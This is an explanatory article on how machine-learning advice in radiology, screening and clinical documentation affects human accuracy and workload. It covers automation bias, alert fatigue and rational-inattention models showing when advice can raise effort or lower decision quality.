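# Human-AI teaming: how machine-learning support changes accuracy and workload at work

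## What machine support is, and how accuracy and workload are measured

In human-AI teaming, a machine supplies a prediction, an alert, a score or a draft, and a person remains responsible for the result. For example, when a radiologist reads a chest X-ray, software may display beside the image the probability that the patient has a particular disease. The radiologist also has the patient's notes, which help explain what the image shows. A cloudy patch can be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points toward pus from pneumonia, and cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough. The software uses only the image, so its probability does not account for the cough.

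In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) put 227 professional radiologists in this position. The machine's probability gives the radiologist more information but also one more thing to think about. Whether such advice improves the decision, and whether it adds to the work, depends on which human tasks the machine replaces, which new ones it brings, and what the researchers measured.

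### Four ways to use a machine

The radiologist's case is an example of advice shown during the decision. Such advice removes very little work. It may shorten the search, but the radiologist still reads the whole image. It also adds work, because the radiologist has to check each mark or number, decide whether to believe it, and reconcile it with the rest of the case. Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham timed ten readers of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) using a commercial tool that marks suspicious regions. AuntMinnie's trade report on the experiment, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases without marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Images that attract many marks may be harder to read anyway, so the marks may not account for the whole nine-second difference.

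A machine can also serve as a second reader. British breast screening uses double reading, in which two people examine each mammogram independently. If they disagree, a further human review, called arbitration, decides. Some centers also send every agreed recall to arbitration. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used Google's software as the second reader on the past records of 50,000 women. This removes one full human reading for nearly every woman, but people have to resolve the new disagreements between the human reader and the software.

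In triage, the machine's score determines how much human attention a case gets. Low-scoring mammograms might go to one reader or to none, and high-scoring ones to two. This removes routine readings and leaves people with fewer easy cases. Someone also has to choose the score cutoff and keep auditing the cases below it, which get little or no human review.

In the last arrangement, the software writes a draft and the worker edits it. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, followed emergency departments where software listens to the conversation between clinician and patient and writes the medical note. The clinician no longer composes the note but has to check it against what the patient said, correct it and sign it, because the draft can contain errors such as a wrong dose.

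### Accuracy and the two kinds of error

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the true state or, where that is unknown, a stated expert standard. This single figure leaves out a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people come for screening, 10 of them have the disease, and a machine raises an alert for some of the 1,000.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
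| Alert | 9 true positives | 99 false positives | 108 |
| No alert | 1 false negative | 891 true negatives | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Suppose a machine screens 1,000 people for a condition that 10 of them have. A false positive is an alert for someone without the condition, and a false negative is a failure to flag someone who has it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the machine flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears, here 891 of 990, also 90%. Accuracy is the share of all people it classifies correctly, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. A machine that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate but miss all 10 people with the condition.

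Only 9 of the 108 alerts are true, about one in twelve, because the machine flags 99 of the 990 healthy people and 9 of the 10 sick ones. If 500 of the 1,000 people had the disease, the same machine would raise 450 true alerts and 50 false ones, and nine alerts in ten would be right. The high proportion of false alerts comes from the rarity of the disease as much as from any fault in the software, and rarity affects human readers' results in the same way. At the centers that Warren and colleagues studied, two human readers with arbitration recalled 4.2% of women for further tests. Only 18% of those recalled had cancer, even counting cancers found over the following 39 months.

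The two errors seldom cost the same. In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, a person who believes that the disease is present with probability *p* should act when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative.

A radiologist who considers a missed disease nine times as bad as a false alarm should order follow-up when the probability of disease is above 10%, while one who weighs the errors equally should do so only above 50%. They may therefore make different decisions about the same patient even when they agree on the probability. Machine support can raise sensitivity simply by making people more willing to order follow-up, in which case specificity will usually fall. If sensitivity and specificity both rise on the same cases, people have become better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

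Measuring diagnostic accuracy requires knowing which patients are sick. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors order it mainly for patients they already suspect have the condition. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists to assess every case, and counted a disease as present when the average of their probability estimates exceeded 50%. This is a reasonable standard, and patients would probably do well if every diagnosis matched it, but a reader who sees something the panel overlooked is counted as wrong.

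The choice of which cases count as true can change accuracy figures more than any machine does. Warren and colleagues report a sensitivity of 48% for two human readers with arbitration when the count includes cancers that appeared between screening rounds or at the next round three years later. For cancers found at the screening itself, the same readers had a sensitivity of 92.6%.

### Three measures of workload

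Workload can mean the time a case takes, the number of tasks people have to do, or the mental effort the work demands. One can fall while another rises, so a claim that a machine "reduces workload" is hard to assess without knowing which the researchers measured.

The number of tasks is the easiest measure of workload to count, but also the easiest to get wrong, because work taken from one person may pass to another. At both of Warren and colleagues' screening centers, the software halved the number of human readings, though the saving is 46% after allowing for images that the software could not handle, which still need two people. Meanwhile, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 (142%) at the center that arbitrates only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 (22%) at the center that arbitrates every recall. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*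 (2026) cites two other evaluations in which a machine reader raised arbitrations, by 38% and 11%.

At the first center, the software saved 23,019 readings and added 1,267 arbitrations. An arbitration would have to take about 18 times as much staff time as a single reading to cancel the gain, which seems unlikely, so total work very probably fell. But Warren and colleagues note that different professional groups may do the two jobs, and a center short of arbitrators could be worse off even with half the readings gone.

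Mental effort is harder to measure because only the person doing the work can report it. Researchers usually use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from the American space agency. The full version asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, but researchers often shorten it. Kashiouris and colleagues used three questions and converted the answers to a scale of 0 to 100. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, averaged five questions on a scale of 1 to 7, so a fall of one point is a much larger change on their scale.

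Yu and colleagues' experiment shows that time and effort don't always change together. They randomly assigned about 1,000 people to do small tasks, such as adding two numbers or summarizing a paragraph, either alone or with a chatbot. On the easier versions of the tasks, people took longer with the chatbot (70.2 seconds) than without it (60.2 seconds). Yet across all the tasks, people with the chatbot rated the effort lower (1.74) than people working alone (2.36). They spent most of their time writing the prompt, 48.7 seconds on average, and the rest dealing with the answer. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but people would still have to write the prompt with a newer one.

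The result for effort is less settled than the result for time. In another of their experiments, people could choose whether to use the chatbot, and those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who did not (2.11 against 1.99). People who chose the chatbot may have found the task harder to begin with, so the result from random assignment is more trustworthy. Time savings also have to be measured, because people's predictions can be far off. A separate group predicted that the chatbot would save 55.7 seconds per task, but the measured saving was 7.5 seconds, too small to distinguish from zero.

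The emergency notes show a similar split in a real workplace. Kashiouris and colleagues compared AI-drafted and ordinary notes by the same clinicians and found that editing an AI draft took practically as long as revising their own, although clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI-drafted note. Rated workload fell by 40 points out of 100, but that figure rests on 25 survey answers before the software arrived and 15 afterward, from a staff of 329. Timing started only once a first draft existed, so the study did not measure any time clinicians saved by not writing one and cannot show how long the whole note took.

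In a 2024 model by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, machine advice can make a rational person more accurate while also leading them to use more mental effort.

### What automation leaves to people

Engineers encountered much of this long before machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants and aircraft, where automatic systems had taken over routine control. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, often with little thought about how to support that work. The operator usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

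Bainbridge argued that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by removing the easy parts. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than in ordinary operation. But an operator who has spent months watching the system is out of practice and lacks the current picture of the plant that comes from controlling it. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture.

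Even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge drew this point from Norman Mackworth's experiments on vigilance, the ability to pay attention over a long period. Also, if an organization installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to say which of its decisions are wrong.

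Bainbridge also mentions a study by Ephrath in which computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. She gives the study one sentence and her source is a conference talk, so it is weak evidence of how common this pattern is. In another study she cites, an autopilot harmed performance on a single simple control task but improved it in a complex cockpit simulator, which suggests that help is most useful to people who already have too much to do.

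The half-hour limit does not carry over directly to radiologists, because they read one image after another instead of watching a dial on which little happens. But people searching for something miss it more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) cites experiments in which accurate computer marks reduced this effect, while inaccurate ones led people to rely on them too much and miss more cancers. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites an estimate that aids below about 70 to 75% reliability can leave people worse off than having no aid. People often rely on flawed aids anyway, to save mental effort for other tasks.

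Automation bias means giving machine advice too much weight, and automation neglect means giving it too little. Agarwal and colleagues measure this by estimating one weight for the machine's evidence and one for the person's own. They call it bias when the machine's weight is larger and neglect when it is smaller. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that too much reliance can produce. In errors of commission, a person follows wrong advice, and in errors of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

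*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), which reports the Nottingham mammography experiment, found omission errors in particular. The ten readers judged the same 60 cases twice, first alone and six weeks later with the software. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software. On the 14 healthy cases that the software wrongly marked, their specificity improved from 21% to 39%. The researchers deliberately included many of the software's mistakes in the test, so these figures describe what may happen when the software errs but don't show how often it errs.

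Alert fatigue is a weakening response to alerts after a person has received many of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, wrote that the concept was poorly defined and separated two possible causes. The first is overload, in which people have too much work and spend too much effort telling useful alerts from useless ones. The second is desensitization, in which people respond less to the same alert as it is repeated. Timing also matters. Hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose.

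Researchers often use the share of alerts that people override as a sign of fatigue, but a high share can also come from correct decisions. In the table of 1,000 cases, someone who dismissed 99 of the 108 alerts could be right every time. To detect fatigue, researchers would need to know how many of the nine correct alerts the person also dismissed, and whether they dismissed more of them as the alerts went on.

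## A model in which better advice means more mental effort

Someone who misses a cancer because the software missed it, or who dismisses an alert out of habit, is using machine advice badly. In *Human and Machine*, published in *Management Science*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) used a mathematical model to study how advice affects a person who uses it well. She weighs all evidence correctly and knows how reliable the machine is, but finding anything out takes mental effort. They proved that accurate advice always makes her decisions more accurate overall, but can lead her to make more errors of one kind and spend more effort.

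### Attention at a price

The model belongs to rational inattention, a theory in which people choose how much information to process by weighing its value against the mental effort required. The economist Christopher Sims developed the theory in the early 2000s. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) explains that people have far more information available than they can process, so their mistakes depend partly on what they choose to look at. They look harder when more is at stake or when doing so takes little effort. If they already hold a strong enough opinion, they may not look at all.

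Suppose a doctor has to say whether a patient has a disease. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. Before she examines the case, she believes the disease is present with probability *μ*, her prior belief. Boyacı and colleagues call the state in which "yes" is the right answer "good" and the other state "bad", so in this example the good state is the one in which the patient is sick.

The theory needs a measure of how much information the doctor processes, and the usual choice is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

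*H*(*μ*) = −*μ* ln *μ* − (1 − *μ*) ln(1 − *μ*)

Entropy is zero when someone is certain and highest, at about 0.693, when they think the two states are equally likely. The information the doctor processes is the average fall in her entropy between opening the case and deciding. Each unit takes mental effort, which the model counts as a loss of *λ*, measured in the same units as correct answers. Time pressure or a second task raises *λ*.

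At *λ* = 1, a doctor who starts at 50% would need 0.693 units of mental effort to become certain. Raising her chance of being right from 50% to 100% is worth only 0.5 units, so she will not make that effort. But she can also take a partial look, and she chooses the look with the greatest benefit after subtracting the effort it takes.

### What the doctor does alone

How closely she examines a case depends on *k* = e^(1/*λ*). If she examines it at all, she ends up with odds of *k* to 1 in favor of one answer or the other. At *λ* = 1, *k* is about 2.7, and she decides when she is 73.1% sure. At *λ* = 0.5, attention takes half as much effort, *k* is about 7.4, and she decides when she is 88.1% sure.

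Her prior belief may already be stronger than that, in which case looking is not worth the effort. She therefore decides immediately unless her prior lies between two thresholds:

lower threshold = 1 / (e^(1/*λ*) + 1)

upper threshold = e^(1/*λ*) / (e^(1/*λ*) + 1)

At *λ* = 1 the thresholds are 26.9% and 73.1%. She doesn't examine the case outside this range; she says no below 26.9% and yes above 73.1%. At *λ* = 0.5 the thresholds are 11.9% and 88.1%, so she examines many more cases. Boyacı and colleagues derive her accuracy, errors and effort from the same quantities.

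| | Prior between the thresholds | Prior below the lower threshold | Prior above the upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *k* / (*k* + 1) | 1 − *μ* | *μ* |
| False positives | (*μ*(*k* + 1) − 1) / (*k*² − 1) | 0 | 1 − *μ* |
| False negatives | (*k* − *μ*(*k* + 1)) / (*k*² − 1) | *μ* | 0 |
| Effort cost | *λ* [*H*(*μ*) − *H*(*k* / (*k* + 1))] | 0 | 0 |

Between the thresholds, accuracy does not depend on the prior. A doctor who starts at 30% and one who starts at 50% end up equally accurate, because the one who starts at 50% has the harder case and works harder. Maćkowiak and colleagues list this as a common feature of rational inattention, where small changes in the starting belief often leave the possible final beliefs unchanged.

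The two error rates are shares of all patients, so they are not the complements of sensitivity and specificity. The doctor's answer after looking is wrong with probability 1/(*k* + 1), whether it is yes or no. A higher prior leads her to say yes more often, which produces more false positives and fewer false negatives, but the total error rate stays the same.

Her mental effort equals the effort required per unit of information multiplied by the drop in entropy from her prior to her final belief. It is greatest when her prior is 50% and falls to zero when her prior reaches either threshold.

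### Adding the machine

The machine assesses part of the evidence, such as the image, and gives the doctor the result without any mental effort on her part. She still has to examine the rest herself, such as the patient's history. A negative reading proves that the disease is absent. A positive reading doesn't prove that the disease is present, but it raises her belief that it is from *μ* to *μ*⁺.

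If 20 of 100 patients are sick, *μ* = 0.2. If *μ*⁺ = 0.5, half of the patients with positive readings are sick. Every sick patient gets a positive reading, so the machine flags 40 patients and correctly clears the other 60. In general, the share of patients it flags is *μ*/*μ*⁺. The doctor makes no errors and spends no effort on the cleared patients. Her overall results with the machine are the average of her results on the cleared and flagged patients, weighted by the size of each group.

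| | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives | Effort cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *λ* = 1, alone | 80.0% | 0% | 20.0% | 0 |
| *λ* = 1, with the machine | 89.2% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.044 |
| *λ* = 0.5, alone | 88.1% | 1.3% | 10.7% | 0.068 |
| *λ* = 0.5, with the machine | 95.2% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.066 |

At *λ* = 1, the doctor working alone starts with a 20% chance that each patient is sick, which is below the lower threshold of 26.9%. She therefore says no to everybody, making no effort and missing all 20 sick patients. With the machine, she still makes no effort on the 60 patients it clears. But the other 40 each have a 50% chance of being sick, well inside the thresholds, so she examines each of them with an effort of about 0.111. Her effort averages 0.044 over all 100 patients. She gets 73.1% of the 40 right, and her mistakes are split equally between false alarms and missed patients.

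She is better off despite the extra work. For her, an effort cost of 0.044 is equivalent to losing 4.4 percentage points of accuracy, but her accuracy has risen by 9.2 points. Boyacı and colleagues prove that this net value, accuracy minus effort cost, never falls. In their model the same person makes the effort and gets the benefit, but in a workplace the patient and the employer may get much of the benefit while the doctor does the extra work.

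### Why a busier doctor may work more

At *λ* = 1, the machine raises the doctor's effort because it makes cases worth examining that otherwise would not be. Working alone, she believes the patient is probably healthy. She would need a lot of information to overturn that belief, and attention takes her too much effort for the examination to be worthwhile. After a positive reading from the machine, she is no longer confident enough to skip the case.

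Without the machine, the doctor at *λ* = 0.5 was already examining all 100 patients, with an effort of 0.068 each. With the machine she examines only 40, but each takes 0.164 because a patient at 50% is harder to judge than a patient at 20%. Her average effort across all 100 patients falls slightly, from 0.068 to 0.066. In this example, the machine switches from reducing effort to increasing it at a *λ* of about 0.51.

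Whether effort rises therefore depends on where the two beliefs fall relative to the thresholds.

| Prior belief | Belief after a positive reading | Effort with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | Below the lower threshold | None, as before: she says no regardless of the reading |
| Below the lower threshold | Between the thresholds | Rises from zero |
| Below the lower threshold | Above the upper threshold | None, as before: she follows the machine |
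| Between the thresholds | Between the thresholds | May rise or fall |
| Between the thresholds | Above the upper threshold | Falls to zero |
| Above the upper threshold | Above the upper threshold | None, as before: she says yes unless the reading is negative |

The machine saves the most effort when it confirms what the doctor already suspected. Suppose that 70 patients in 100 are sick and a positive reading raises her belief that a patient is sick to 90%. At *λ* = 1, she would examine every patient if she worked alone, with an average mental effort of 0.029. With the machine, she examines none and follows its reading for each patient. Her accuracy rises from 73.1% to 92.2%, with fewer false positives and fewer false negatives.

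The machine adds the most effort for a doctor who is just busy enough that, working alone, she would not examine cases, and it adds less for busier doctors. In the example with 20 sick patients, the added effort peaks at about 0.056 at *λ* = 0.72, where the doctor working alone has just stopped examining cases. The increase falls to 0.044 at *λ* = 1 and 0.024 at *λ* = 2, because a very busy doctor looks only briefly at the flagged cases. If positive readings raised her belief only to 40%, she would stop examining even those cases once *λ* passed about 2.5.

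### Why accuracy cannot fall

The proof of the accuracy result is short. The three accuracy formulas in the first table combine into one:

*A*(*μ*) = the largest of 1 − *μ*, *k*/(*k* + 1) and *μ*

The curve of accuracy against the prior starts at 100%, where the doctor is sure that the disease is absent. It falls to *k*/(*k* + 1) at the lower threshold, stays level until the upper threshold and then rises back to 100%. The curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it.

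The machine splits the prior into two beliefs, 0 after a negative reading and *μ*⁺ after a positive one. Their average, weighted by how often each occurs, has to equal the prior, because the doctor can't expect evidence to move her belief in a particular direction. Jensen's inequality states that for a convex curve, the average of the heights at two points is at least the height at their average. Therefore

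*A*(*μ*) ≤ (1 − *μ*/*μ*⁺) · *A*(0) + (*μ*/*μ*⁺) · *A*(*μ*⁺)

The left side is her accuracy alone, and the right side is her accuracy with the machine. In the example at *λ* = 1, the curve's height is 100% at 0 and 73.1% at 0.5. The straight line between those two points has a height of 89.2% at 0.2, above the curve's 80%.

A similar guarantee does not hold for each kind of error separately. In the basic model, sick patients never get a negative reading, and a positive reading makes the doctor more willing to diagnose the disease. False negatives therefore cannot rise, but false positives can. They rise when the doctor did not strongly expect the disease beforehand, as in both halves of the worked example.

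### Machines that make mistakes and doctors who doubt them

Few real machines have negative readings that are always right. Boyacı and colleagues extend the model to a machine that sometimes flags a healthy patient or clears a sick one. If the doctor knows both error rates, she can use Bayes' rule to update her belief that the patient is sick after each reading. A negative reading now lowers that belief without taking it to zero. Her two possible beliefs still average out to her prior, so the convexity argument still applies and her accuracy cannot fall.

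But false negatives can now rise. Suppose that 80 patients in 100 are sick and the machine is wrong about 10% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. At *λ* = 1, the doctor working alone says yes to everybody, which gives 20 false positives and no false negatives. The machine flags 74 patients, 72 of them sick, and she says yes to them all. It clears the other 26, but 8 of those are sick, so she believes each has a 31% chance of being sick. This is just above the lower threshold, so she examines them. On average, false negatives rise from 0 to 6.4 and false positives fall from 20 to 2.6, so accuracy rises from 80% to 91%.

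Her effort also rises slightly, from 0 to 0.009. In the basic model, a doctor who strongly expects the disease never puts in more effort with the machine than without it. An unreliable negative reading gives her a reason to think harder, because it casts doubt on an answer she would have given automatically.

Boyacı and colleagues treat mistrust in much the same way. They give the doctor a trust level *γ* between 0, where she ignores the machine, and 1, where she trusts it completely. Her belief is (1 − *γ*)*μ* + *γμ*⁺ after a positive reading and (1 − *γ*)*μ* after a negative one. They conclude that accuracy still cannot fall at any level of trust, but that false negatives can rise if she doubts the machine and strongly expects the disease.

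The second conclusion needs care, because the model calculates the errors from the doctor's own beliefs. If negative readings are in fact always right, no sick patient receives one, so doubting them can't lead her to miss anybody, and a positive reading still makes her more willing to say yes. She expects more false negatives but doesn't make more. The increase is real only if the machine does clear some sick patients, as she suspects.

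### When one error is worse than the other

So far a missed disease and a false alarm have counted equally. Boyacı and colleagues also allow for unequal errors by setting the value of catching a sick patient at 1 and the value of correctly clearing a healthy one at *δ*. The thresholds become

lower threshold = (1 − e^(−*δ*/*λ*)) / (e^(1/*λ*) − e^(−*δ*/*λ*))

upper threshold = e^(1/*λ*) × lower threshold

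They find that the general pattern of results still holds. As *δ* rises, the machine increases false positives and effort over a wider range of beliefs. *δ* is usually low when missing a disease is dangerous, and a low *δ* makes both increases less common.

A doctor who considers a missed disease nine times as bad as a false alarm has *δ* = 1/9. At *λ* = 1, her thresholds are 5.8% and 15.7%. In the worked example, 20 of 100 patients are sick, so each patient's 20% chance of disease is above her upper threshold when she works alone. She therefore orders follow-up for everybody, which produces 80 false positives. With the machine, she orders it only for the 40 flagged patients, and false positives fall to 20. She misses no sick patients and makes no mental effort in either case. When the two errors counted equally, the same machine increased both false positives and effort for the same patients.

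Unequal errors also change what the accuracy result means, because the machine is then certain to improve the value of this doctor's decisions but may reduce the share that are correct. Suppose that she sees 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are sick. Without the machine, each patient has a 5% chance of disease, which is below her lower threshold, so she clears them all. She is right 95% of the time but misses all 50 sick patients. The machine then flags 300 patients, including every sick one. Each flagged patient has a 16.7% chance of disease, which is above her upper threshold, so she orders follow-up for all 300. She now misses nobody but raises 250 false alarms, and her accuracy falls to 75%. By her own weighting she has done much better, since missing 50 patients was as bad as raising 450 false alarms.

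Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove this more general version in *Does AI Help or Harm?*. They measure decision quality by the expected payoff of the final action, leaving out the cost of effort. They show that with two states, advice never lowers this payoff, whatever the payoffs and the finite set of actions, for a broad family of information costs that includes the entropy cost. Advice can lower the payoff when there are three states.

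### How much depends on the assumptions

Boyacı and colleagues assume that the cost of attention is proportional to the change in entropy. This is convenient, but people do not seem to follow it closely. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2023) report laboratory experiments in which people were more attentive when incentives changed to favor it, as the theory predicts, but their behavior did not fit the entropy cost. The exact thresholds and effort figures above are therefore best read as illustrations. The accuracy result is more secure, because Chen and colleagues show that it holds without the entropy formula.

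This result depends on the doctor being free to choose any kind of look, however slight or thorough. In an appendix, Boyacı and colleagues instead give her a fixed test that is right 70% of the time and takes mental effort equivalent to 10 points of accuracy. A doctor whose belief starts at 50% uses the test and reaches 70% accuracy. Suppose a positive machine reading raises her belief to just over 60%. The test would then add less than 10 points of accuracy, so it is not worth the effort, and she says yes without it. Including the patients whom the machine clears, her accuracy is about 67%, lower than without the machine. With the fixed test, the curve of accuracy against prior belief jumps at the points where she stops testing, so it is no longer convex and Jensen's inequality does not apply.

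Boyacı and colleagues see this as a reason to reject the fixed-test model, because they do not find it credible that free, perfectly accurate information would make someone's decisions worse. That seems too quick, because the doctor in the example is better off overall when she skips a test that is no longer worth its price. Many medical tests, such as biopsies, are also all-or-nothing. The researchers' assumption fits someone studying an image, who can look for two seconds or two minutes, better than it fits someone ordering tests.

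The assumption that machine advice takes no effort to understand matters more for workload. All the added effort in the model goes into examining the patient, and none into checking the machine's output. Checking would add to the clinician's effort and could make her worse off if it took enough. In the model, extra work arises only because the machine's reading makes a case worth examining or harder to judge, and it would arise even with a perfect interface.

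### From a theorem to a headline

ESMT Berlin, the researchers' business school, announced the paper in a May 2023 press release titled *Workplace machine learning improves accuracy, but increases human's workload, too*. The headline presents a possible effect as a general one. The release is more careful, saying that the extra effort can "often" occur, but even "often" goes beyond the paper. A theorem can identify the combinations of *μ*, *μ*⁺ and *λ* for which effort rises, but showing how often workers meet those combinations would require workplace measurements, which the researchers did not make.

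The paper compares two sets of formulas, though a reader of ESMT Berlin's release could easily think that it tested real people. The release states that "a machine learning model was used" to compare human decisions with machine-aided ones. It also warns that a machine may increase the time a decision takes, but the paper's model includes the effort of processing information, not time. Testing the prediction would require timing real people with and without advice, as researchers have done with radiologists.

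The release also warns that if a disease is rare and time is short, introducing a machine would lead to "more misdiagnosed patients", but the paper's result concerns healthy patients. In the worked example at *λ* = 1, misdiagnosed healthy patients rise from 0 to about 5 in 100, while total misdiagnoses fall from 20 to about 11. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) makes a similar mistake when it summarizes the finding as better accuracy with a possible increase in "error rates". When accuracy rises, total errors fall, even if one type of error becomes more common.

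Later in the release, ESMT Berlin also reports the opposite case, in which the machine tends to confirm what the person expected and both errors and effort fall. The headline leaves out that the same theorems predict less work for some doctors, and that the result depends on how common the disease is and how busy the doctors are.

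## When advice lowers accuracy or weakens effort

The guarantee that advice cannot make a rational doctor less accurate applies when there are only two possibilities, such as sick or healthy, but doctors often face more. A patient might have a severe illness that needs treatment, a mild one that treatment would help a little, or a condition that makes the treatment dangerous. Chen and colleagues proved that in a case like this, free and perfectly correct advice can make a rational doctor's decisions worse, because she may stop looking for something worth finding.

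The quality of her decisions here again means the value of the final action before subtracting her effort, which other people cannot easily observe.

### Why a third possibility matters

When there are only two possible states, the doctor's belief is a single number that all evidence either raises or lowers. Advice can change how much she investigates, but not which question she investigates, because there is only one. The quality of her decisions is then always a convex function of her belief so, as before, Jensen's inequality implies that advice can't lower that quality on average.

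With three states, one examination may help answer several questions. If the advice settles the most important one, the others may no longer justify an examination. Chen and colleagues prove that advice can't lower quality if quality is a convex function of belief, and that otherwise advice with only two possible messages lowers it for some starting belief.

The example has three kinds of patient. Leaving a patient untreated has a value of 0, and the effort cost is the entropy cost with *λ* = 1.

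| Patient | Share of patients | Value of treating | Treated without advice | Treated with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 30% | 1 | 44.5% | 0% |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Severe | 10% | 3 | 85.6% | 100% |

Treating everybody would be worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = −1.2 per patient, so a doctor who did not examine anyone would treat no one. An examination is worth the effort if the average of e^(value of treating/*λ*) across the patients she might be seeing is above 1. Here it is 2.85, mostly because of the severe patients, so she examines everyone. Her effort is 0.244, and the quality of her decisions is 0.364.

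Now software identifies every severe patient without error. The doctor treats those patients, which contributes 0.1 × 3 = 0.300 to quality. Of the remaining patients, one third are low-risk and treatment would harm the other two thirds. The average for this group is 0.94, just below 1, so she neither examines nor treats any of them. Her effort falls to zero and quality falls from 0.364 to 0.300, a loss of 17.6%.

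Among 1,000 patients, the software helps the doctor treat 14 more severe patients and avoid giving 9 others a harmful treatment. But 133 low-risk patients no longer get a treatment that would have helped them, and the share of correct decisions falls from 81% to 70%. If each missed low-risk patient counts as a loss of 1, the losses total 133 and the gains about 69. Working alone, the doctor found many of the low-risk patients while looking for the severe ones. Once the software finds the severe ones, the benefit of treating low-risk patients doesn't justify the effort of a separate search.

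The doctor herself is better off with the software, because quality minus effort rises from 0.120 to 0.300. She gives its advice exactly the weight it deserves, so she isn't showing automation bias, and training her to trust it less would not address the problem.

With the entropy cost, advice can never lower quality minus effort. Chen and colleagues also give an example with a different cost formula, in which advice lowers quality by 22.5% and quality minus effort by 21.1%. Effort also falls, but not enough to make up for the worse decisions. People's behavior in laboratory experiments does not closely match the entropy cost, so advice may not always benefit the person who receives it.

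### When attention moves to the easy cases

Advice can also redirect a search without ending it. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a worker sorts cases into four categories. Three are serious, each making up 12.7% of cases, and a correct answer in any of them is worth 30. The fourth is routine and makes up 62% of cases, and a correct answer is worth 5. Attention takes so much effort (*λ* = 100) that the worker does little better than guessing.

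Without advice, she never answers "routine", because guessing one of the serious categories is worth 3.8 on average, while always answering "routine" is worth 3.1. She therefore uses her limited attention to tell the serious categories apart. The software then gives a weak hint, which raises the probability of "routine" to 70% for 80% of cases and lowers it to 30% for the rest. At 70%, answering "routine" is worth 3.5 and guessing a serious category only 3.0, so after the 70% hint she answers "routine" 85% of the time.

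| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases sorted correctly, per 1,000 cases | 153 of 380 | 72 of 380 |
| Routine cases sorted correctly, per 1,000 cases | 0 of 620 | 480 of 620 |
| Share of all cases sorted correctly | 15% | 55% |
| Average value of a decision | 4.594 | 4.567 |
| Effort cost | 0.402 | 0.218 |

The average value falls by only 0.6%, so this example is evidence that harm is possible, not that it is large. The accuracy figures are more worrying. The worker now gets fewer than half as many serious cases right, yet an evaluator who looked only at the share of correct answers would conclude that the software had more than tripled her accuracy and cut her effort. Chen and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under the entropy cost when a correct answer is worth the same in every category, or when there are only three categories. They recommend checking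 accuracy in each category and recording how much follow-up testing and review people still do.

### Why better advice can hurt before it helps

If some piece of advice lowers quality, there is a way to improve the advice gradually so that quality first falls and then rises. In the treatment example, suppose the software can assess only some patients and gives no message for the others. Quality is 0.364 when it assesses no patients, 0.332 when it assesses half of them, and 0.300 when it assesses all of them, so the doctor's decisions get worse as she gets more information.

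Suppose the developers then improve the software so that, for a growing share of patients, it also separates the low-risk patients from those whom treatment would harm. Quality rises, but it returns to 0.364 only when the software can do this for 21% of patients. It reaches 0.600 when the software can do this for everyone. The software lowers quality when it leads the doctor to stop searching but cannot yet replace that search. This is one possible path, and many improvements would help from the start.

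The same problem can arise when advice becomes easier to understand. Chen and colleagues drop the assumption that reading the machine's output takes no effort, and let the person decide how closely to read it. In their numerical example, quality is 3.71 when the advice takes too much effort to read, because the person ignores it and investigates for herself. Quality falls to 3.47 when reading takes no effort. It is lowest, at 3.45, when reading takes a moderate effort, because she reads the advice only partly but still doesn't investigate. A clearer explanation may therefore not improve decisions, even for a reader who understands it perfectly.

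### Mistaken beliefs about the machine

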